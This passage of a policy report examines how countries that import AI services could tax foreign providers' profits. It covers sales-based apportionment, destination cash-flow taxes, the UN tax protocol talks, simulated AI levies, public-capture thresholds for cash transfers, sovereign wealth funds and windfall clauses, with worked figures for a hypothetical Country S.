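The broader formula also gives the group a reason to move its machines. If its assets are worth 100,000 million in total, moving 1,000 million of chips from a country that taxes profits at 20% to a hub that taxes them at 5% would shift 133 million of profit to the hub and save 20 million a year, before any top-up tax. That saving is 2% of the chips' value, four times what the same chips would save a hub company under the permanent rules of the global minimum tax. Customers are much harder to move, which is the main economic argument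 for counting only sales.

Countries would also have to use the same formula. If the home country counted only payroll and every other country counted only sales, the home country would claim 32,000 million and the others 24,000 million. The group would owe tax on 56,000 million after earning 40,000 million.

### The destination-based cash-flow tax

A country could tax foreign sellers by the location of their customers without working out worldwide profit. Under a destination-based cash-flow tax, a company pays tax on its sales in the country and immediately deducts wages and other local costs, including the full price of equipment. It can't deduct imports, and it pays no tax on exports. Foreign companies that sell directly to households register for the tax and pay it themselves, as they do for VAT.

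At a rate of 20%, the subsidiary in Country S would deduct its 50 million of local costs from sales of 1,000 million, but not the 920 million it pays for the model, so it would owe 190 million instead of 6 million. If the provider had no subsidiary, businesses would lose a deduction worth 140 million, and the tax on household subscriptions would be 60 million.

This is very close to VAT, except that businesses can deduct wages. The deduction matters when a business replaces staff with imported AI. In the earlier example, businesses with sales of 4,000 million and other costs of 2,000 million replaced a wage bill of 1,500 million. If those sales and other costs were all local, their tax would rise from 100 million to 400 million, because they could deduct the wages but not the AI. Before VAT, the treasury would lose 150 million instead of 290 million.

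Like other cash-flow taxes, it falls on rent and spares the normal return. A company can't avoid it by moving the model or the data centre. It is less clear whose rent is taxed, because economists expect the country's currency to rise in response. If the currency rose by 25%, businesses' AI bill would fall from 700 million to 560 million in local money. That saving would exactly offset the lost deduction, and the provider would still receive the same amount in its own currency. Exporters would earn less local money but pay no tax on it. The treasury would gain on imports and lose on exports, and the two would roughly cancel out if exports paid for imports.

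After such an adjustment, the tax would fall mainly on profits and savings that residents spend at home, and the foreign provider would keep its rent. The provider would bear part of the tax only if it cut its price to keep customers, or if the currency adjusted slowly or incompletely. A country that uses the dollar or the euro has no exchange rate of its own, so its wages and prices would have to rise instead, which could take years.

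No country has adopted this tax. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed it in 2016 but dropped it in 2017 after retailers that import their goods opposed it. Deducting local wages but not imports may also break world trade rules. Exporters would have costs to deduct but no taxable sales, so the government would owe them refunds, which a treasury short of cash would struggle to pay.

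### The United Nations talks

African governments have tried to move decisions about these rules from the OECD to the United Nations. According to *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026), they object that poorer countries have had little say in the existing rules. In 2022, Nigeria proposed a resolution for the African Group, a bloc of 54 states. The resolution led to negotiations on a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services.

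The United States left the committee's February 2025 meetings on the first day. Its delegate called the convention's goals "unwelcome overreach" and promised to oppose the outcome (Shrier, *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*, 2025). France and four other countries then proposed that the committee decide only by consensus. They lost by 98 votes to 42, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

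The committee tries for consensus first. If that fails, a simple majority is generally enough, but decisions on the substance of a protocol need two-thirds, according to both EY (2025) and PwC's *UN kicks off negotiations on international tax cooperation; US withdraws* (2025). The vote only settles the text, and the treaty won't apply to a country that refuses to ratify it.

The first full draft of the services protocol came out in July 2026. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) explains that the draft would let the customer's country tax payments for services up to a maximum rate, which has been left blank. A provider with no local presence could instead choose to pay tax on "a reasonable allocation of its profits", which takes into account the country's share of the provider's revenue. This brings a version of formula apportionment into the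 talks, but the draft doesn't define "reasonable".

ICTD, a tax research centre, compares this with Article 12B of the UN model treaty in *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross border services*. That article multiplies local revenue by the company's profit margin and assigns 30% of the result to the customer's country. ICTD also warns that the draft refers to the profit of the company providing the service, not that of its whole group. The table shows, in millions, what three readings would mean for Country S. The last assumes that the provider signs its contracts through a group company with a margin of only 3%.

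| Reading of "reasonable allocation" | Profit assigned | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Group profit, divided by sales | 400 | 80 |
| 30% of that amount, as in Article 12B | 120 | 24 |
| The contracting company's profit, divided by sales | 30 | 6 |

The provider would choose whichever tax was lower. If the maximum rate on payments were 5%, the tax on 1,000 million of sales would be 50 million. The provider would pay this tax under the first reading and the tax on profit under the other two.

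Kenya fears that multinationals will use the word "reasonable" to argue that their profits belong offshore, where they keep their intellectual property, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). American companies dislike the wording too. The National Foreign Trade Council, an American business association, supports taxing net profit in principle but considers this rule too undeveloped to judge, according to its *Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol* (2026). After the August session, Tax Justice Network asked negotiators to do more work on formulas in its *submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026).

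At the August session, European delegates objected to taxing gross payments and wanted each country to choose which of its existing treaties the protocol would override. A few stayed away for part of an afternoon. The African Group replied that withholding is the only practical method for countries that can't audit foreign companies' profits, and opposed giving countries full freedom to choose. The July draft leaves the question open. ICTD finds that existing treaties cover 81% of the world's imports of services but only 11% of low-income countries' imports. A protocol that left those treaties alone would therefore change little overall, though it could still matter to some poor countries.

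### AI in the negotiations

The July draft defines automated digital services as those delivered over the internet or another network with minimal human involvement. Its list of examples includes cloud computing and search engines but not AI. The list is open-ended, so an AI subscription probably qualifies anyway. In August the African Group asked to add AI services to the list and to change the definition to "no or minimal" human involvement to make sure it covers autonomous AI. Russia also wanted the text to mention AI. At a separate meeting of the UN's tax committee, participants suggested also updating the definition in Article 12B, because the amount of human work behind AI services varies (RegFollower).

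A US official made clear in June 2026 that the United States opposes this kind of discussion. The objection has little direct effect at the UN, where the United States no longer negotiates, but it matters more at the OECD, which makes decisions by consensus.

The committee began its sixth session in Nairobi on November 30, 2026, two weeks after a revised draft of the main convention came out (Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). Countries disagreed along familiar lines in the first week. Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU countries, asked for optional protocols and a convention that complements the existing rules, according to the running updates in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025). African countries wanted firmer obligations. Three more sessions are due in 2027, and the final texts should reach the General Assembly that September.

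### What home countries and hubs would lose

Suppose the provider is American and books all 40,000 million of its profit in the United States, which accounts for 40% of its sales. Amount A would let other countries tax 4,500 million of that profit. If the United States gave up its tax of about 14% on this amount, it would lose 630 million. Dividing all profit by sales would move 24,000 million to other countries, and the United States would lose about 3,400 million in tax. It would gain some tax from foreign companies that sell to Americans, but most of the leading AI companies are American. Google pays over 80% of its company tax in the United States, which provides less than half of its revenue, according to the Windfall Trust.

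An American AI company could prefer Amount A to widespread DSTs, even though the US Treasury would lose money under Amount A. If every foreign market charged a 3% DST, the provider would pay 1,800 million on its foreign sales and might get no credit for this at home. Under Amount A, it would pay those countries 900 million, assuming they all charge 20%, and would receive relief.

A hub with few customers would lose the most from a sales formula. The hub in the earlier example collects 50 million in tax on its share of the profit from Country S, and it would lose almost all of that tax under a sales formula. It would keep more if the formula also counted payroll and assets, so a country such as Ireland, with many technology staff and data centres, has a reason to prefer the broader formula.

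Much of Europe buys its AI from abroad, which is a reason to side with Country S, but it also has tax to lose because the UN protocol covers nearly all services, including those that European companies export. Britain accepts that market countries have a case for taxing more of the profit of the largest and most profitable multinationals, but not that they have a general right to tax based on sales. Low-income countries have much less to lose. Heckemeyer and colleagues found no large multinational with its parent company in a low-income country, so these countries would give up hardly any tax on companies of their own.

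### What market countries could do without the United States

A group of market countries could agree to tax the provider's worldwide profit in proportion to local sales. If they accounted for 30% of its sales, they could tax 12,000 million of its profit and, at a 20% rate, collect 2,400 million. A provider short of chips might abandon a single country such as Country S, but it would struggle to find other buyers for 30% of its output without cutting its prices.

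The members could get most of the information they need. Listed companies publish their worldwide sales and profit. Multinationals also give tax authorities country-by-country reports, but these are less useful. Heckemeyer and colleagues point out that they don't show direct exports to a country where the group has no presence. VAT returns could fill that gap, because foreign sellers declare what they sell to households, and local businesses declare the services they import.

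Treaties are a bigger obstacle, because this would be an income tax and a member's treaty with the United States would normally block it. The UN protocol wouldn't solve this, because it applies to companies resident in the countries that join. It could help when an American group sells through an Irish company, but only if Ireland joined. Members with no treaty with the United States could start at once, though the provider might pay tax twice on the same profit.

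Members whose treaties block the profit tax could charge a common digital services tax (DST) instead. At 3%, it would raise 900 million from the whole group's sales. The United States could still threaten tariffs, but together the members might buy enough American goods to threaten tariffs in return. The United States could also offer better trade terms to any member that left. Countries that have already promised the United States not to impose discriminatory DSTs would find it hard to join.

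## Whether the revenue could pay for redistribution

At Country S's present level of AI spending, no tax on the provider would pay for much redistribution. Suppose the country has a million adults and produces 20 billion a year. Taxing the provider's profit after dividing it among countries by sales would raise 80 million, or 80 per adult. Even taking the provider's entire rent of 400 million wouldn't cover unemployment benefits, which would cost 600 million a year if none of the displaced workers found new jobs.

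The rent in this example is only 2% of output. It could become much larger if AI took over more of the work people do now, but governments would also lose more wage tax revenue.

### A simulated economy that imports its AI

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country, with Britain in mind, that gets its robots and AI from foreign companies. The simulation follows 2,000 households over 600 periods and records every payment as someone else's receipt, so money can't appear or vanish.

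Robots work alongside routine workers, and AI works alongside the more skilled half of the workforce. Anyone can build more robots, so competition pushes their return down to an ordinary level, as it does for the computers that run the AI. But the AI model itself is scarce, so its foreign owner charges a mark-up for using it.

Wossnig sets this mark-up at 25% of the value added in the part of the economy that does cognitive work. Local businesses pay it as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profit, just as businesses in Country S deduct their AI subscriptions. Once automation is complete, the fee equals about 13% of the country's annual output. That figure follows largely from the assumed 25%, which Wossnig calls illustrative. No leading model company yet reports a lasting rent this large.

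The table shows the long-run results of taxing the robots, the AI or both.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government's net worth, years of output | Foreign share of the capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0% | 0.9 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 2.8 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 0.9 | 40% |
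| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 3.2 | 48% |

Ordinary company tax raises almost nothing, because businesses deduct the fee and competition removes most of their other profit. The robot tax is easy to collect but misses the AI rent. The levy does much better, partly because its base is broad. At a 10% rate it raises 3.7% of output, so it must apply to AI revenue worth 37% of output, nearly three times the rent. At the 3% rate common among digital services taxes, the same base would raise only about 1.1% of output.

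Without a tax on the rent, the foreign owner uses its fees to buy local companies and ends up with about 70% of the country's capital. A tax leaves it less to invest. The government can save the revenue and build up its own stake, or pay it out immediately. Paying out the revenue from the withholding tax produces the most equal distribution of wealth in the table but adds nothing to public savings.

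Wossnig also runs the simulation with a domestic owner, as in the United States. The fee then stays in the country and foreign ownership doesn't rise. But wealth becomes less equal, because the fee goes to residents who own shares. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one household has it all, is 0.60 instead of 0.54. A 5% wealth tax lowers it to roughly the level with a foreign owner. A country that imports its AI can't use a wealth tax this way, since the owner lives elsewhere.

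### How the owner's response changes the results

The results above assume that the owner supplies as much AI after the tax as before. If it supplies less, output falls to about 78% of the untaxed level. Revenue stays at a similar share of output, 3.7%, but that equals only about 2.9% of what the country would have produced without the tax. Revenue still rises with the tax rate up to 40%, the highest rate Wossnig tries. However, Wossnig limits how much output the tax can destroy in each period, so the test doesn't rule out that raising the rate could eventually reduce revenue.

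The 70% figure for foreign ownership is an extreme case. The basic version of the model has no foreign trade in goods, so the owner can spend its fees only on local assets. If it spends everything on the country's goods and ships them home, it buys no local companies and its share falls to zero. The country isn't better off, because less money goes into local investment and output falls by roughly a quarter. Wossnig considers it a reasonable central assumption that the owner splits its spending evenly between assets and goods.

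Moving the servers hardly changes revenue in the long run. The levy raises 3.7% of output whether all the computers are in the country or only a fifth of them, which is nearly true by definition because the levy applies to sales in the country. The owner can reduce revenue more by booking the fee in a hub. In a test that starts with revenue of 7.6% of output, this profit shifting cuts revenue to 5.3% and raises the foreign share of capital from 34% to 48%.

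If competition between models forces the mark-up down to nothing, foreign ownership falls towards zero without any tax, but there is no rent left to pay for public spending. But Wossnig thinks the rent is more likely to grow than to stay at 13%. If model companies gain pricing power and AI businesses replace whole firms, the rent could approach half of output.

### What the simulation leaves out

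The model has no tariffs, tax treaties or global minimum tax. Its 30% withholding tax is higher than treaties usually allow. Wossnig discusses American retaliation separately and sees three choices for an importing country: tax the rent and accept retaliation, encourage competition and give up the revenue, or do neither and let ownership move abroad.

The model also leaves out VAT, so it can't be used to compare the levy with one. It doesn't count what buyers gain when AI makes goods cheaper, and it assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so mass unemployment never causes a recession in the model.

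For Country S, the model's most important omission is that the owner cannot raise its price in response to the levy. Wossnig uses "pass-through" to mean the share of displaced work that turns into unemployment, not the share of a tax that is passed on to buyers. Buyers have often paid a large part of existing digital taxes. If they paid all of this one, the 3.7% of output would come from residents, and the foreign owner would keep its rent and could go on buying local companies. The revenue could still pay for redistribution within the country.

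### The cost of a cash transfer

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) says that paying every adult in the United States $12,000 a year would cost about 11% of the country's output. In an importing country with similar incomes, Wossnig's AI levy would cover about a third of this, or $4,000 per adult. The levy and robot tax together would cover nearly half, or about $5,700. These figures assume that the government doesn't need any of the money to replace lost wage taxes.

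In Country S, a transfer equal to 11% of output would cost 2,200 million a year, while a tax that raised 3.7% of output would bring in 740 million. After replacing the 290 million of wage and company taxes lost in the earlier example, the government would have 450 million left, or 450 per adult. But an economy with enough AI to produce that revenue would probably have lost far more than 290 million in wage tax.

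Poor countries could start with smaller payments to fewer people. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries that contain half of the world's poor. It estimates that direct payments of $170 billion a year could cut extreme poverty in those countries from 12% of the population to 1%. That is 19% of the cost of paying everyone, but 5.5 times the total amount by which poor households' incomes fall short of the poverty line. The payments exceed the shortfall because officials can't observe exactly how poor each household is, so some of the money goes to people who need less.

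Extending the programme to the whole world would cost about 0.3% of world output. That is roughly $340 billion if the other half of the poor cost as much to reach as the first. Brookings puts the cost at under $500 per person, apparently counting the people who would leave poverty. The total is not much more than Nvidia's operating profit at its late-2026 rate, but the countries with the most poverty have little right to tax such profits, and their own economies are small.

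Suppose a low-income country has 10 million people and an output of $8 billion. If 4 million of them are extremely poor and the programme costs $400 a year for each, the total is $1.6 billion a year, or 20% of output. Low-income countries collect an average of 13% of output in all taxes. If this country spent 1% of its output on foreign AI, a 10% levy would raise $8 million, or 0.5% of the programme's cost.

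### How much AI income the public would need to capture

Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before the public's share of AI income could pay for a transfer costing 11% of output. The answer depends on public capture, the share of AI income that the government receives through taxes, ownership or other claims. Nayebi calls AI income "AI rents", but it includes the normal return on capital as well as economic rent.

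With Nayebi's figures for the American economy, the threshold works out at approximately:

Required productivity = 3.65 × (T / (C × (1 − k)))^0.66

T is the cost of the transfer as a share of output, C is public capture, and k is the share of AI income that goes to operating and compliance costs. Nayebi sets k at 60%. Productivity is relative to automation before AI, on the 42% of tasks that machines can do. In the model, AI creates no new kinds of work.

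If costs take 60% of AI income and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, it gets 5.8% of AI income. To pay for a transfer of 11% of output, AI income would then have to equal 190% of output (0.11 / 0.058). The last column of the table gives the required AI income for each of Nayebi's examples, which use company tax rates as stand-ins for the share the government captures.

| Example | Public capture | Required productivity | Capital income needed, share of output |
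|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 9.0% | 7.7 times | 306% |
| United States | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| Singapore | 17.0% | 5.0 times | 162% |
| Sweden | 20.6% | 4.4 times | 133% |
| Norway | 22.0% | 4.2 times | 125% |
| Japan | 29.7% | 3.5 times | 93% |
| One-third capture | 33.0% | 3.2 times | 83% |

Nayebi concludes that raising public capture from about 15% to a third would substitute for a large improvement in AI, lowering the threshold from 5.6 to 3.2. But in the last column, the first five thresholds require capital owners to receive more than the whole economy produces, so they are impossible to reach in this model, however good AI becomes. With costs of 60%, a government would need to capture at least 27.5% of AI income to pay for the transfer at all. Much of the difficulty comes from the deduction for costs. Without it, the United States would need capital income of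 76% of output, which is possible but would leave workers with less than a quarter of it.

A smaller transfer is more realistic. At the American rate of capture, a payment costing 5% of output would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive as earlier automation and capital income to make up 86% of output.

An importing country's company tax rate is a poor guide to how much of the AI rent its government collects. Country S has a rate of 20%, but it collects only 6 million in company tax from a provider with a local subsidiary, or 1.5% of the rent. Nayebi accepts that importing countries depend more on withholding taxes, reporting rules and joint audits than on their company tax rates. In Nayebi's model, monopoly profits also make the transfer easier to fund because the government can tax them, but Country S mostly can't tax them.

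### Buying shares in AI companies

A government can also receive AI income as an owner, by setting up a sovereign wealth fund (a public fund that invests in shares and other assets) and spending the returns. Nayebi points out that the tax rates for Singapore and Abu Dhabi understate their public capture for this reason. Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its invested reserves.

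Korinek and Lockwood see government funds that own shares as insurance. If AI progress stalls, the fund earns a modest return, but the government keeps its taxes on wages. If AI transforms the economy, wage taxes shrink while the shares are likely to rise in value. Owning shares doesn't require a treaty or a taxable presence, and it gives the United States less reason to retaliate than a tax would.

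The problem is paying for the shares. Norway built the world's largest sovereign fund from its oil revenue. The fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, recalled in *The Finance Speech* (2026) that the first payment, in May 1996, was about 1.98 billion kroner. By the end of 2025 the fund held about 21,300 billion kroner. Country S has no oil, so it would have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow to buy the shares.

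If the fund could pay out 4% of its value each year without shrinking, Country S would need a fund of 2,000 million, a tenth of a year's output, to match the 80 million from a tax on the provider's rent. Saving 1% of output, or 200 million, each year would build a fund of about 2,400 million in ten years if it earned 4% and paid nothing out. The fund could then pay out 96 million a year. A transfer of 11% of output would require a fund of 55,000 million, nearly three times the country's annual output. Borrowing would get the fund started sooner, but the government would still owe the full debt if share prices fell.

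A fund also has to pay the market price, which already reflects the profits that investors expect. Country S would therefore earn only a normal return unless AI companies did better than expected. In Wossnig's simulation, the right to collect the untaxed licence fee is worth about 2.2 years of the country's output. An importing country would have to raise that money before it could buy back the income, whereas it could collect part of the income through a tax without buying anything.

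### If AI shares fall

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates how much Norway's fund could lose if spending on AI failed to raise productivity. In its "AI correction" scenario, the fund's shares lose 53% of their value, its bonds gain 10%, and the whole fund loses 35%, or about 7,400 billion kroner. With the same mix of assets, Country S's fund of 2,000 million would shrink to 1,300 million, and the 4% payment would fall from 80 million to 52 million. A fund that held only AI companies could lose much more.

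This risk has already caused the fund losses. It lost 1.9% in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of American technology shares, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.2 trillion sovereign wealth fund posts a 1.9% loss* (2026). It recovered by the summer, but Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reports that it then lost 8% of its value, more than $160 billion, in a little over four months to early November, again mainly because of American companies. Bonds don't always offset such losses. They lost 3.5% in the third quarter while shares rose slightly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026).

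Tangen warns that a long market slump could reduce the fund's payments to the government just as tax revenue fell and spending on unemployment benefits rose (Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*). AI could cause a similar problem even if the technology worked well. If cheap open-weight models replaced office workers, Country S would lose wage taxes while competition destroyed the profits of the AI companies whose shares it owned. Korinek and Lockwood's insurance works only if AI companies keep enough of the gains. Country S could spread the risk by also buying shares in companies that use AI, since those companies might keep some of the savings.

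Foreign governments are another risk. Norges Bank Investment Management warned in September 2026 that in an extreme case its fund could face higher taxes, new regulation or even confiscation abroad. If most of Country S's fund were in American companies, the United States could reduce the fund's income by raising the tax on dividends.

### Windfall clauses and sharing across borders

Countries that can't afford shares in AI companies might still receive some of the profits through windfall clauses, in which a company voluntarily promises to give away part of any exceptionally large profit. Korinek and Lockwood class these clauses as private commitments, so a country can't count on the money unless companies sign binding agreements that name the recipients.

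The choice of recipients matters as much as the amount. Suppose the provider, whose worldwide profit is 40,000 million, promised to give away 10% of everything above 20,000 million, or 2,000 million. Country S would get 20 million if the provider divided the money by sales, but about 0.3 million if it paid the same amount to each of the world's roughly 6 billion adults. Poor countries with many people and few AI subscriptions would do better from equal payments, but each adult would receive only about 0.33 a year.

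*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a windfall clause as a treaty between rivals. In its model, developers rush to release advanced AI because the winner takes nearly everything. Guaranteeing the loser a share gives developers less to lose by waiting to test for safety, and an equal split removes the incentive to rush. Such a treaty could make AI safer for everyone, but its payments would go to the other competitors, not to countries that only buy AI.

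No general rule of international tax law requires a home country to share its revenue from AI with the countries where the customers live. Nayebi argues that other countries also have a moral claim, since workers, users and writers in many countries contribute to AI, and suggests internationally governed funds as one possible response. Current American proposals are mostly domestic. Wossnig describes a plan by Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, to protect American workers with a token tax, and Amodei's suggestion of a 3% levy on revenue from AI models. If such a levy covered exports and the provider passed it on in full, customers in Country S would pay about 30 million a year to the US Treasury.
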